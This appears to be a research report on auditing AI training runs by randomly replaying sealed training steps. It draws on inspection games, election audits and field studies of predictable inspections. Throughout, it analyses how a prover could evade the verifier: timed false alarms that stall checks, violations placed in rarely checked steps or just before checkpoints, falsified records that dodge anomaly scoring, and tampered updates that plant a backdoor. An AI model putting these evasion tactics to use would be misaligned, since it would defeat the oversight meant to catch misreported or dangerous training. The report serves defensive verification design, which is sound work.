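Stopping a check can save time when check times vary widely, for example because a machine sometimes hangs. *On the Minimum Achievable Age of Information for General Service-Time Distributions* (Champati, Avula and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which each job is equally likely to take 1 unit of time or some longer time t. If t is greater than 2, the sender can lower the average peak age, which is the age just before each new reading arrives, by abandoning any job that hasn't finished after 1 unit and sending a fresh reading.

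A verifier needs a result for the same step rather than a fresh reading, so restarting is worthwhile only at a larger t. After 1 unit, the old attempt needs another t − 1 units. If the verifier restarts every attempt that takes longer than 1 unit, it needs two attempts on average, which take 2 units in total. Restarting therefore saves time on average only if t is greater than 3 (own calculation).

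Interrupting jobs helps most when a few take extremely long. In *Taming the Heavy Tail*, Li, İnce and Uysal (2026) simulated such delays using a combined penalty for the age of information, new readings and interruptions. Allowing interruption reduced the average penalty by up to a factor of 30. When the delay has a finite average but infinite variance, the average age can be infinite without interruption. Their later paper, *Optimal Preemption* (2026), proves that interruption can keep it finite.

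These results assume that a new attempt gets a new random service time. That is reasonable when a faulty machine causes the delay, but not when the step itself takes long to check. Suppose the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the verifier abandons any replay longer than 80 steps. The verifier would never finish checking the last 20 steps before each checkpoint, so a prover could safely cheat in a fifth of the run (own calculation). The verifier can restart a stuck check on another machine, but the step has to stay in the queue until an attempt finishes.

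Interruption also does less harm when the verifier can save its partial progress. A verifier replaying 50 steps from a checkpoint can save the state after each one, so it loses at most one step of work if interrupted. If a zero-knowledge proof of a whole step consists of separate proofs for each operation, the prover can keep the finished ones. The old check still finishes later, and its records take up storage for longer.

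An urgent warning, such as a sign that the prover is copying the model out of the building, can also justify an interruption. Interrupting the current check produces the urgent result half a check time sooner, on average, than running the urgent check next. That saves about eight minutes if D = 1,000 and a training step takes one second, but three and a half hours if each check requires a seven-hour proof (own calculation). The verifier should usually let the current check finish in the first case, but interrupt it and resume it later in the second.

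### When the prover can trigger the interruption

If the verifier interrupts random checks to investigate warning signs, the prover may be able to use false alarms to stop the checks it wants to avoid. For example, it could include an unusual but permitted batch of data that makes the measured error jump.

Suppose every alarm makes the verifier drop the current check for good. With D = 1,000, a prover could stop all the random checks in a 100,000-step run with about 100 alarms, but it only needs to stop checks of steps in which it cheated. If it cheats in 1,000 steps and the verifier draws 0.1% of all steps, the verifier will draw one violation on average. One well-timed alarm would usually be enough (own calculation), and a verifier that looked for an unusual number of alarms would not detect it.

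If the verifier restarts the interrupted check from the beginning, the prover can keep it from finishing by raising another alarm before each attempt ends. A prover that can see when a check starts can time its alarms to do this. Moltafet and colleagues found that even random interruptions, if repeated, can delay completions a great deal. If the verifier instead resumes the check from where it stopped, each alarm delays the check only by the time needed to investigate that alarm. The prover can then stall the check only by raising enough alarms to occupy the whole facility.

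Alarms must therefore not take over the capacity reserved for random checks. The model of Moltafet and colleagues includes part of this idea, since several sources share one server and each may interrupt only its own jobs. In an audit with this rule, a new alarm could replace the investigation of an earlier alarm but never stop a random check.

That rule alone is not enough, because alarms could still occupy the facility whenever it became free. In Moltafet and colleagues' two-source example, the server discards any update that arrives while it is processing an update from the other source. When one source rarely sent updates, raising the other's rate increased the sum of their average ages, because the busier source occupied the server more of the time.

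Random checks therefore also need a guaranteed share of the time. A single facility could run four random checks, then one check in response to an alarm, and repeat this cycle throughout the run. With D = 1,000, it would complete about 80 random checks in 100,000 steps, however many alarms the prover raised (own calculation). If no alarm were waiting after the fourth random check, the verifier could run another random check. A verifier with ten facilities could reserve eight of them for random checks. Many false alarms would then delay only the investigation of other alarms.

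## Should some steps be checked more often than others?

The schedules so far give every training step the same chance of selection. If all steps are worth the same to a cheating prover and take the same amount of work to check, the verifier can't do better.

Suppose the verifier can check s of n steps, and the prover wants to cheat in k of the n. If the prover chooses those k steps uniformly at random, it escapes detection with probability C(n − k, s)/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps out of n. This holds however the verifier picks its s steps, so no rule can reduce the prover's best chance of escape below that probability. If the verifier is equally likely to check any set of s steps, the prover has exactly that chance wherever it cheats (own calculation).

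If some steps are checked less often than others, a prover that knows the rates can put its violations in those steps. Suppose a verifier with 100 checks for 100,000 steps selects each step in one half of the run with probability 0.15% and each step in the other half with probability 0.05%. A prover that puts its 1,000 violations in the second group lowers the chance of being caught to 39%, from 63% under a uniform rate of 0.1% (own calculation).

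### Matching the rate to the gain

Steps are unlikely to be equally worth checking. Tampering with an update late in a run may have a more lasting effect than tampering with an early one, because less training follows that could undo it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud found in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that small language models fit a batch of data best immediately after training on it, and that the effect then fades.

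For a single violation with gain g and loss F, the deterrence threshold is g/(g + F). If step i has its own gain g_i, the verifier can apply the same formula step by step and check it with probability

p_i = g_i/(g_i + F)

A violation in any one step then brings the prover nothing on average, and slightly higher rates make it a losing bet.

Suppose ten of 1,000 steps have a gain of 50, the other 990 have a gain of 1, and F is 100. Each valuable step must then be checked with probability 50/150, or one third, and each ordinary step with probability 1/101, or about 1%. The expected number of checks is 10/3 + 990/101, or about 13. Checking all 1,000 steps at the highest rate would take about 333. If the verifier spread 13 checks evenly, the prover would still gain about 48 on average from a violation worth 50 (own calculation).

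The prover may also cheat in several steps at once. Suppose that the gains add up to a total G, that one failed check costs the prover all of G as well as F, and that the verifier draws each step independently. The prover escapes the check of step i with probability 1 − p_i = 1/(1 + g_i/F), so it escapes altogether with probability

1/[(1 + g_1/F)(1 + g_2/F)…]

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 + G/F plus further terms that are never negative, so the chance of escape is at most F/(F + G). At that chance, the expected gain equals the expected loss, so no combination of violations gives the prover a net gain on average (own calculation). For example, a prover that cheats in two of the valuable steps loses 11 on average.

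Checking one step must not make a check of another more likely. If the verifier used a single die roll to decide whether to check all ten valuable steps or none, each step would still have a one-third chance of being checked, but a prover that cheated in all ten would gain 300 on average. Drawing exactly one step from each block is safe, because when checking one step rules out checking others, the verifier catches a prover that cheats in several steps at least as often as it would with independent draws (own calculation).

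### Violations that are worth more together

The proof fails if violations are worth more together than separately. Suppose ten tampered updates are worth 1 each on their own but together plant a backdoor worth 50. If each step is checked with probability 1/101, the prover escapes detection with probability 91% and expects to gain about 36 (own calculation).

Election auditors face an extreme case of this, because altered votes help a cheat only if there are enough of them to change the winner. An auditor recounts the paper ballots of selected precincts by hand and compares them with the electronic totals. In *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2008) ask which precincts to select when some are much larger than others. They assume that the cheat knows the selection probabilities, because the law may prescribe the selection method.

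One of their rules starts from v_i, the most by which fraud in precinct i could shift the margin between the top two candidates. The auditor selects the precinct independently with probability

p_i = 1 − e^(−v_i/w)

The chance of missing every corrupted precinct is the product of the chances of missing each one, e^(−(v_1 + v_2 + …)/w). This depends only on the total shift, so the cheat gains nothing by choosing a few large precincts over many small ones. The auditor sets w so that any fraud big enough to reverse the result is likely to be caught.

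The saving can be large. In a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, 640 precincts ranged from 132 to 1,637 votes. Aslam and colleagues suppose a winning margin of 1%, a cheat that switches at most 20% of the votes in a precinct, and a required confidence of 92%. Fraud in the seven largest precincts would then be enough to change the result, so an auditor using equal probabilities must select 193 precincts and recount about 95,155 votes. Under the exponential rule, the largest precinct has a 41% chance of selection and the smallest 4%, and the auditor selects 93 precincts and recounts 50,937 votes on average. An auditor who selected 93 precincts with equal probability would have only 67% confidence.

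The same rule corrects the backdoor example. To deter a joint gain of 50 when F is 100, the chance of escaping detection must be at most 100/150, or two thirds. If the ten steps contribute equally, each must be checked at a rate of 1 − (2/3)^(1/10), or 4%. If any ten of the 1,000 steps could create the backdoor, the verifier needs about 40 checks instead of 10 (own calculation). However, it is hard to know that ten steps are enough for a backdoor. Election auditors can work out how many votes would reverse a result, but nobody has a comparable formula for tampered updates.

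### When there are too few checks

A single facility with D = 1,000 can run only one check per 1,000 steps, not 13 or 40. Game theorists have studied how to allocate so few checks.

*Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) considers a violator that cheats at no more than one of several sites. The inspector puts its effort into the most profitable site until that site is no more attractive than the next one, then into both, and so on. If the sites are training steps, the most valuable steps are checked at a rate of (g_i − δ)/(g_i + F), where δ is what the prover can still expect to gain. Steps worth less than δ get no checks. In the example, the verifier would pick one of the ten valuable steps at random, so each would have a 10% chance of being checked, and δ would be 35 (own calculation).

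Their paper also gives an example with seven sites in which the inspector's benefit from inspections drops from 50 to 33 when its budget rises just past 5 units. At that point, the violator has begun to divide its cheating between the first site and a second one that has had almost no inspection. Yet the violator's expected gain falls steadily as the budget grows. A verifier who wants to deter cheating should therefore judge such a schedule by how much a violator can still expect to gain by cheating, not by how many violations are caught.

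Leaving some targets unguarded can also be optimal when the adversary hides many things. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, model a smuggler who spreads goods of different values over several locations, and an inspector whose teams differ in how well they detect the goods. The best plan divides the locations into zones, with equal detection probabilities within each zone, and leaves some locations uninspected.

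This advice would be dangerous for a training run. Both games limit what the adversary can do in unguarded places. Deutsch and colleagues allow only one violation in total, and each of McCann and Dahan's locations holds a limited number of items. But a prover facing the 10% rule could cheat in all 990 unchecked steps and collect a payoff of 990 without any risk.

In monetary-unit sampling, an auditor selects accounts with probability proportional to their book value, so any account with a recorded value can be chosen. An account of $50,000 is 50 times as likely to be selected as one of $1,000. Aslam and colleagues, who mention this method under its older name, dollar-unit sampling, recommend a similar one for simple elections, with repeated draws in proportion to the possible shift in votes. In the Ohio example, the method they recommend requires recounting slightly fewer votes than the exponential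 rule.

The table compares three ways to draw a single check from the 1,000 steps, with F still at 100. The last column shows the prover's expected gain from its best combination of violations (own calculation).

| How the verifier draws its one check | Chance for a step worth 50 | Chance for a step worth 1 | Prover's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from the ten valuable steps | 10% | 0% | 990 |
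| Equally from all steps | 0.1% | 0.1% | 532 |
| In proportion to gain | 3.4% | 0.07% | 324 |

The gains of all 1,000 steps add up to 1,490. Under proportional draws, a prover that cheats for a total gain of G is caught with probability G/1,490, whichever steps it chooses. Its expected gain is

G(1 − G/1,490) − 100G/1,490

which peaks at 324 when G is 695. So one check doesn't deter this prover under any of the three rules. It would if the loss were 1,490, as much as the prover could gain from cheating everywhere (own calculation). A verifier that can't afford more checks should therefore try to raise the penalty before it starts leaving steps out.

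Proportional draws depend on the figures used to set them. A company reports its own book values, and a debt it leaves off the books has no chance of selection. The number of voters in a precinct is harder to falsify, because officials can compare the number of electronic votes with that of paper ballots. Auditors of a training run mostly have to rely on figures that the prover reports.

### Using warning signs to choose steps

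A verifier can't tell from a training record how much a prover gained from a violation, so designers have looked for signs that a step is suspicious. Proof-of-Learning, the 2021 scheme that many later designs built on, has the verifier recompute the largest weight changes first. But a prover who knows this rule has good reason to keep its dishonest updates small. Other researchers later published successful attacks on the scheme.

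Choi and colleagues proposed a broader set of signs in 2023. The verifier looks for sudden jumps in the weights or in the error on data held back from training. It also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data that the prover claims to have just used. For a model with 124 million weights, running these tests on 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much computing as the training run. The verifier then retrains any suspicious segment from one checkpoint to the next, which was 1,000 steps in this experiment.

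Their protocol also retrains some segments chosen at random. If a prover added undeclared data to every segment, none would stand out from the others, so the verifier uses the random segments to learn how far the weights should normally move. But the paper acknowledges that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still go undetected.

Xia and colleagues tested this kind of targeting with exact replay. Their verifier uses two figures from each sealed record: the change in the reported error, or loss, since the previous step, and the size of the weight update. It measures how far each figure lies from the run's median, scales the two distances to make them comparable, and adds them to get an anomaly score. About 80% of the draws go to the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest are made with equal probability from all the steps not yet selected. A high score never counts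 as proof of cheating, since only a replay can lead to rejection.

The researchers planted five violations in each of six 200-step training runs of a 7-billion-weight model. In three runs, the violations were steps that used four times the declared learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. The high-anomaly group caught 9 of these 15 violations. In the other three runs, the prover skipped updates, and the group caught only 1 of 15, probably because the learning rate shrank toward zero over each run, so even honest updates varied widely in size.

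Ten draws with equal probabilities would include at least one of five violations 23% of the time. Targeting raised that chance to 64% in each of the learning-rate runs. For skipped updates, the chance fell to 5% in two runs and rose to 30% in the one where the targeted group contained a violation. These probabilities were calculated from the rankings, not measured in complete audits.

Xia and colleagues measured audit time on 100-step runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights. They calculated how many draws each method needed for at least a 90% chance of selecting a violation, then timed audits of that size on one honest run, so that no audit could end early with a rejection.

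| Planted violations | Number in high-anomaly group | Draws, equal / targeted | Median audit time, equal / targeted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raised learning rates | 2 | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s | −49% |
| Ten raised learning rates | 5 | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s | +38% |

The researchers chose these numbers of draws knowing which steps they had tampered with. A real verifier wouldn't know how many violations there were or how many were in the group, so it couldn't tell that 12 draws were enough, or that it needed 46. The timings also come from one short training run, and each median is based on only three to six audits. They show how much time a good signal could save, but a verifier couldn't count on saving that much.

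### Why every step needs a minimum rate

The prover writes the records that determine the scores, and sealing those records doesn't make them true. In one test, Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the violating steps with smooth, ordinary-looking ones and sealed the records again. None of the violations reached the high-anomaly group, and the verifier needed 92 draws out of 200 steps for a 90% chance of selecting a violating step, compared with 74 under equal probabilities. A false figure is itself a violation that a replay would expose, but a prover that has already cheated in a step adds little risk by also falsifying its record.

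A prover may not have to lie, because the group always contains 15% of the steps, and unusual but permitted data in honest steps can push dishonest ones out of it. This is harder if the client fixes the order of the data in advance, as *OVIG* requires, but a developer training its own model usually chooses the order itself.

The verifier can limit the damage with a uniform floor, a share of its checks that it draws with equal probability from all steps. The next table assumes 100 checks in a 100,000-step run with 1,000 violations. Targeted checks come from a high-anomaly group of 15,000 steps. In the middle column, that group contains 60% of the violations, as in the learning-rate experiment, and in the last column the prover has kept all of them out of it (own calculation).

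| Share of checks in the uniform floor | Detection if the signal works | Detection if the prover evades it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 63% |
| 50% | 92% | 39% |
| 20% | 97% | 18% |
| 0% | 98% | 0% |

Lowering the floor from 50% to 20% gains five percentage points when the signal works and loses 21 when it doesn't. The trade-off looks even worse for a verifier facing a strategic prover, because the prover decides whether the signal works.

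The floor should therefore be large enough to deter the prover by itself. In the earlier example, where a 10% risk of detection was enough to deter the prover, 100 uniform checks deterred any violation of at least 106 steps. With only 20 checks in the floor, a prover that evades the signal does not face a 10% risk until it cheats in 526 steps (own calculation). Checks beyond the floor can follow the warning signs, which helps catch software faults and careless cheating, since neither is disguised to look normal.

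Xia and colleagues' rule rounds up the number of targeted draws, so a verifier with four draws or fewer makes no uniform draws (own calculation). A prover that kept its violations out of the high-anomaly group would then run no risk of being caught. The simplest correction is to set aside the uniform draws first.

### When some steps cost more to replay

A replay starts from the last checkpoint, so the last step before a new checkpoint takes the longest to check. The verifier should not select such steps less often to save time, because the deterrence threshold depends on the prover's gain and loss, not on how long a check takes. If the verifier did select them less often, a prover would move its violations to them.

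Selecting steps with equal probability still protects some more than others, because a replay also checks the steps it passes through. Suppose the prover saves a checkpoint every ten steps, and the verifier can replay 1,100 steps of a 100,000-step run. If the verifier picks target steps with equal probability and replays from the preceding checkpoint to each target, it can check 200 targets, at an average of 5.5 replayed steps each. The first step after a checkpoint is replayed whenever any step in its interval is a target, so it has about a 2% chance of being checked. The last step in the interval has only a 0.2% chance, because it is replayed only when it is the target itself.

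If the verifier instead draws whole intervals and always replays all ten steps, it can cover 110 intervals, and every step has a 1.1% chance of being checked. That is 5.5 times the chance that stopping early gives the least-checked steps, for the same amount of replay. Stopping early checks the first five steps of each interval more often, but a prover that knew the rule would cheat just before the checkpoints (own calculation).

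Experiments by Xia and colleagues show how much replay can add to audit time. With their 7-billion-weight model, replaying a step took about 3.6 seconds, while loading a checkpoint took 0.1 seconds. Their verifier checks each target separately. If a target comes immediately after a checkpoint, the verifier also replays the previous interval to confirm the reported change in loss. When they selected all 100 steps of a run, the verifier replayed 395 steps. Selecting fewer steps doesn't always reduce audit time proportionally. In the first row of the timing table, targeting cut the number of draws by 68% but the audit time by only 49%.

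More frequent checkpoints shorten the replay but take up training time. Xia and colleagues estimate the following overheads for ten draws from a 200-step run with a 7-billion-weight model.

| Steps between checkpoints | Share of training time spent saving | Replay time for the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 35 s |
| 5 | 1.0% | 96 s |
| 20 | 0.2% | 297 s |

They chose five. These figures are for LoRA, where a checkpoint contains only the small add-on and takes up tens of megabytes. Saving so often during full training of a large model would take far more storage.

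Checkpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, though. In the example with ten valuable steps among 1,000, suppose the prover saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and the valuable steps fall at random between them. The ten steps need 3.3 checks on average, which means replaying about 168 steps. If the prover also saves the state immediately before each valuable step, those checks mean replaying only 3.3 steps. For a model with 405 billion weights, the ten extra copies of the weights would take up 8.1 terabytes (own calculation).

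## What have other inspection regimes shown about predictable checks?

The case against predictable checks rests mainly on theory, which assumes that the prover works out the schedule and uses every gap in it. It is hard to tell whether real people and organisations do this, because inspectors usually know only what they see during inspections. A few economists have found settings where a second source of information, such as a satellite or an undercover shopper, also covers times when no inspector is there.

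### A published calendar

US counties must keep fine particles in the air below national limits. Because staff have to collect filters and analyse them in a laboratory, which is laborious, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure only every sixth day. It publishes the dates before the year begins. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends.

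Little else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle, so chance and weather are unlikely to explain the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found no such gap around sites that measure every day, or around about 800 monitors that mostly follow the same six-day calendar but track pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day site closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on those days rather than moving them to other days.

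The gap was much larger than this average at the times that mattered most. It was over 7% when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was almost no gap when the county's air had been clean. If ground readings fell in the same proportion as satellite readings, a month with a true average of 16 would be recorded as just under 15 (own calculation).

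Zou couldn't observe who was responsible, but local governments probably played a part. They were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants run at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift production. Coal power plants, by contrast, often run around the clock, so a one-day cut would be very costly.

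A prover has far more freedom than either kind of plant, because it can switch from declared to undeclared data between one training step and the next with almost no effort. The 1.6% gap is therefore a very poor guide to how much a prover would exploit a known audit schedule.

Zou found that measuring every third day reduced the gap to less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. More frequent measurement is fairly cheap for the EPA, which put the yearly cost of a site at $21,000 for sampling every sixth day and $41,000 for sampling every day, or about twice the money for six times as many samples. At a replay facility, by contrast, six times as many checks take six times as long.

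The other remedy is a random calendar. Zou notes that random visits at short notice would be hard to combine with the fieldwork, and that local polluters might learn of a random calendar drawn up at the start of the year. A verifier who uses a public beacon to pick sealed records at random avoids both problems.

Some local governments may also have switched their monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped working when the same governments forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The equivalent in a training run is a record that goes missing after the verifier selects it for checking. The results support treating such a record as a failed check.

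### Warning shortly before a check

Health inspectors in Las Vegas often check several restaurants in the same casino, hotel or shopping mall during one visit. The first restaurant gets no warning, but the others may hear that an inspector is in the building. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) uses 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants to compare each restaurant's results when it was inspected first with its results when it was inspected later in a visit. Inspectors gave a restaurant 21% more penalty points when they checked it first, and recorded 31% more critical violations, which are those most directly related to illness or injury.

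The raw difference in penalty points was 46%, but more than half of it disappeared once Makofske compared each restaurant with itself and adjusted for the inspector and the time of the visit. The remaining difference came mostly from problems that staff can fix quickly. Makofske suggests sending teams of inspectors, so that several restaurants in a building can be inspected at once without warning.

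These restaurants used a short warning to correct existing violations; they didn't predict the date of the visit. A prover with sealed records can't make such corrections. The Las Vegas results therefore strongly support sealing records before anyone learns what the verifier will check, but announcing when a draw from sealed records will take place would do less harm than these results imply.

Scheduling an inspection in advance gives people more time to prepare. In May 2020, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by scheduled video call. Most other kitchens still got surprise visits. In *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (2024; journal version 2025), Makofske compared 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that didn't.

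Inspectors can miss dirt on video that they would see in person, so Makofske first looked at five rules that inspectors check with a test either way, such as measuring the temperature of stored food. Video inspections found 53% fewer violations of these rules than inspections before the switch, after allowing for changes at the other kitchens. The decrease reversed completely when surprise visits resumed. Nearly all of the decrease had appeared at the first video inspection, so these organisations didn't need practice to take advantage of knowing the date.

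Violations across all rules fell by 39% during video inspections. At the first surprise visit afterward, they were 25% above their pre-pandemic level. Kitchen staff had apparently cleaned up before each call and become less careful between inspections. The pandemic may account for some of this, since it could have disrupted hospitals and nursing homes more than the kitchens in the comparison group.

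If a verifier discovers that a prover could predict its checks for part of a run, it should go back and check randomly chosen steps from that period, which is possible only if the prover has kept the records. The prover may have cheated more in that period than it would have under a random schedule, and clean results from the predictable checks are no evidence against this.

### Fixed and rotating checkpoints

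Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan assigned inspection schedules at random, whereas the studies discussed so far used differences that regulators had created for other reasons. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports on the experiment, a crackdown on drunk driving that involved 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Officers at 75 stations held evening checkpoints on the road they considered best for catching drunk drivers, on the best day of the week. Another 72 stations rotated their checkpoints among the three best roads, on random days. The remaining 76 held no extra checkpoints.

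After the crackdown, the researchers arranged one last checkpoint on each station's second-best road, where the fixed stations had never held one. The table shows changes relative to stations without the crackdown. The percentages for accidents and deaths at fixed stations are this report's calculations from the paper's estimates.

| Outcome | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
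| Accidents at night | −8%, could be chance | −35% |
| Deaths at night | −22%, could be chance | −36%, borderline |
| Drunk drivers caught at the last checkpoint | −32%, could be chance | −63% |

The difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints is statistically clear for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract lists reductions of 17% and 25% for rotating checkpoints, but in the results those figures cover both kinds of station together. The experiment also can't separate the effect of changing the road from the effect of changing the day, because the rotating stations changed both. Police carried out only about 63% of the planned checkpoints, so even the fixed schedule was less regular than intended.

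The fall in arrests at fixed checkpoints could have misled the police into thinking that fewer people were driving drunk. At fixed stations, each additional checkpoint per week reduced the number of drunk drivers caught per night by about 0.5, compared with an average of 1.3 across all checkpoints. At rotating stations, more frequent checks caused no such decline. Accidents hardly fell with the fixed checkpoints, and many drivers were probably taking another road.

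A verifier can make the same mistake with a series of clean checks. If 100 random draws from sealed records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that violations make up less than 3% of the steps (own calculation). But the verifier learns nothing about the other steps if the prover knew in advance which 100 it would check.

Banerjee and colleagues also fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to look for the best way to deploy 20 checkpoints per station. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best plan they found was to spread the checkpoints over 100 days and hold 60% of them away from the main road, which would reduce drunk driving by 67%. Announcing the start of the campaign would raise the reduction to 72%.

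The advice changes if drivers have learned how the police usually operate. The best campaign is then a 20-day burst with 90% of checkpoints on the main road, which reduces drunk driving by 97%. The police should still keep the last 10% for the other two roads, because drivers would otherwise know that those roads had no checkpoints. For the same reason, a verifier needs to give every part of a training run the same minimum chance of being checked.

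The 97% figure depends on how much drivers fear a checkpoint. In the model, the estimated penalty for meeting one is about 72,000, on a scale where the three roads differ in appeal by less than 0.2, and the uncertainty in that estimate is almost as large. With a penalty that large, even a tiny risk deters drivers, but a verifier can't assume that a prover fears detection as much as these drivers did.

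### What sellers learned from inspections

Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the national fisheries agency to randomise inspections during the 2015 ban. The experiment covered 106 groups of sellers, each of which moves between street markets on a weekly timetable. Inspectors visited 39 of the 106 groups on a regular schedule and 44 at unpredictable times. A seller caught with illegal hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers sent undercover shoppers to measure illegal sales.

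The share of stalls selling hake fell 19 percentage points more in markets with unpredictable inspections than in markets with no inspections. With predictable inspections, it fell 6 points more, which could be chance. The difference between the two schedules is statistically significant.

Sellers appear to have moved their illegal sales to safer places and days. In the second half of the month, the same seller was more likely to offer hake in a market that inspectors had not visited. This evidence is weaker because the agency chose which of a group's markets to inspect, partly for practical reasons, but it is consistent with the randomised comparison.

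Some sellers also learned to pass inspections by hiding fresh hake behind the stall, or by putting it on ice and claiming to have frozen it in August, before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks. Inspections reduced sales of openly displayed hake by 18 percentage points. When the shoppers' count included hidden and supposedly frozen fish, the reduction was only 13 points and no longer statistically clear.

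The researchers suggest that each visit taught sellers more about the inspectors' habits, so visiting too often could do harm. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by only 7. In a summary of the research, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that the more frequent visits "backfired". But if frequency made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two schedules would arise by chance 28% of the time. The researchers also hadn't specified their tests of learning in advance. Their model predicts that frequent visits become more effective again in the long run, once sellers have little left to learn.

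More inspections don't always help elsewhere either. Makofske cites an experiment at Indian factories in which doubling inspections led to more citations but no measurable fall in average emissions.

A verifier of training runs should be wary of making fewer checks to keep the prover from learning their blind spots. Fish sellers could discover an inspector's blind spots only by being inspected, but a prover can usually study the checking software before training starts and test it against sample violations. If replay tolerates small differences, the prover can find out how much cheating fits within the tolerance without being checked. Fewer checks would then make cheating less likely to be caught while hiding almost nothing from the prover. It would be better to close the loophole, for example by requiring bit-for-bit agreement.

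### How sharply do people respond to the risk?

In theory, a prover cheats whenever the chance of detection is below the deterrence threshold and complies whenever it is above, but laboratory experiments suggest a more gradual response. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, depending on whether inspectors had found them complying. Compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted, and a simple model in which people don't always choose the best option explained the difference. The experiment tested how people respond to the level of risk but did not test how they respond to predictable timing.

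If a prover behaves like these participants, a detection chance just above the threshold is not enough. Suppose again that the loss is nine times the gain, so the threshold is 10%. A common model of imperfect choice sets the probability of cheating at 1/(1 + e^(−5x)), where x is the expected payoff from cheating divided by the possible gain. The 5 is an assumption, and a larger number would describe a more careful prover.

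As before, an audited fraction of 0.1% puts a violation of 106 steps at the threshold, where this prover cheats about half the time. Doubling the fraction raises the chance of detection to 19% and lowers the probability of cheating to about 1% (own calculation). At D = 1,000, doubling it would require a second facility.

A company or government planning a large training run will probably weigh its options more carefully than a volunteer in a laboratory. But it may misjudge how likely the verifier is to notice cheating, and employees who cheat on their own initiative may not bear the full penalty. Aiming well above the threshold therefore seems sensible, although a verifier can't work out the right margin from the experiment.

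### From many small actors to one capable prover

The Rajasthan drivers and Chilean fish sellers had to work out the schedule from encounters with inspectors and what others told them. A prover would normally know the checking rule from the start, because both sides agree on it before training. The Arizona kitchens are a better comparison because they had appointments, which they took advantage of at once. A fixed schedule of live checks would probably fail sooner in a training run than on the roads or in the markets.

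Unpredictability may also have deterred these people more than it would deter a prover. Drivers who met a checkpoint on one road seem to have avoided other roads where the police never checked, because they overestimated the risk there. A verifier can't count on a prover making the same mistake. Random selection removes the periods when a prover could cheat without being checked, but a prover that can calculate its chance of being caught won't overestimate the risk from a small sample.

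Success also means something different when there is only one prover. A fisheries agency can count a 19-point fall in the share of stalls selling illegal fish as a success, because every sale it prevents protects some fish. If a single developer secretly trains a dangerous model, the compliance of most others is little comfort. Someone responsible for one such run needs to know how the most determined cheat would behave, which none of these studies measured.

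The violations in these studies were also already common. Before the Chilean inspections began, about 43% of stalls in the comparison markets were openly selling hake. Nobody has a similar figure for developers who misreport their training. If nearly all developers would be honest anyway, checks would mainly reassure others, and no schedule could reduce cheating by much. But a predictable schedule could do more damage than in any of these studies if many developers would cheat given the chance.

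## When does announcing a minimum audit rate backfire?

A verifier can announce how many steps it will check while keeping secret which ones. Regulations often include such promises, for example that inspectors will visit every factory at least once a year. These promises can deter cheating, but sometimes they make it easier.

### The case for a public rule

In the one-period inspection game, the verifier does better if it publicly commits to checking with a probability just above the deterrence threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the commitment cuts its average loss per period from 1 to about 0.1, all of it from checking (own calculation). The commitment has to be binding, because a verifier that expects the prover to comply would otherwise stop checking.

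Michael Maschler studied this "inspector leadership" in the 1960s for games with several periods, and von Stengel extended it to several violations. The inspector announces the same random schedule it would have used anyway. In each period, it decides whether to inspect by spinning a "roulette wheel" whose odds everyone can verify. The inspectee then expects the same payoff from complying as from violating. The inspector could make complying strictly better by slightly raising the odds of inspection, so in von Stengel's solution the inspectee complies as long as any inspections remain.

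In the example with four periods and one check, if the verifier loses 1 when it misses a violation and 0.5 when it catches one, its expected loss is 0.86 without a commitment and 0.60 with one. The prover's expected gain is 0.60 either way (own calculation).

A public rule also protects the prover, which can recompute draws from a public beacon and confirm that the verifier isn't misusing its audits. The prover can also estimate how many records it will have to keep.

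These arguments apply to a verifier that announces exact audit probabilities. If it promises only a minimum, the prover has to guess how much more the verifier will audit.

### When the prover takes the minimum for the actual rate

Suppose a prover is considering cheating in one step and would lose 99 times what it could gain if caught, so it cheats only if its chance of being caught is below a threshold of 1%. At D = 1,000, each of the verifier's replay facilities can check 0.1% of the steps. The prover doesn't know how many facilities there are, but thinks two and 22 are equally likely. Its chance of being caught is either 0.2% or 2.2%, which averages 1.2%, so it complies.

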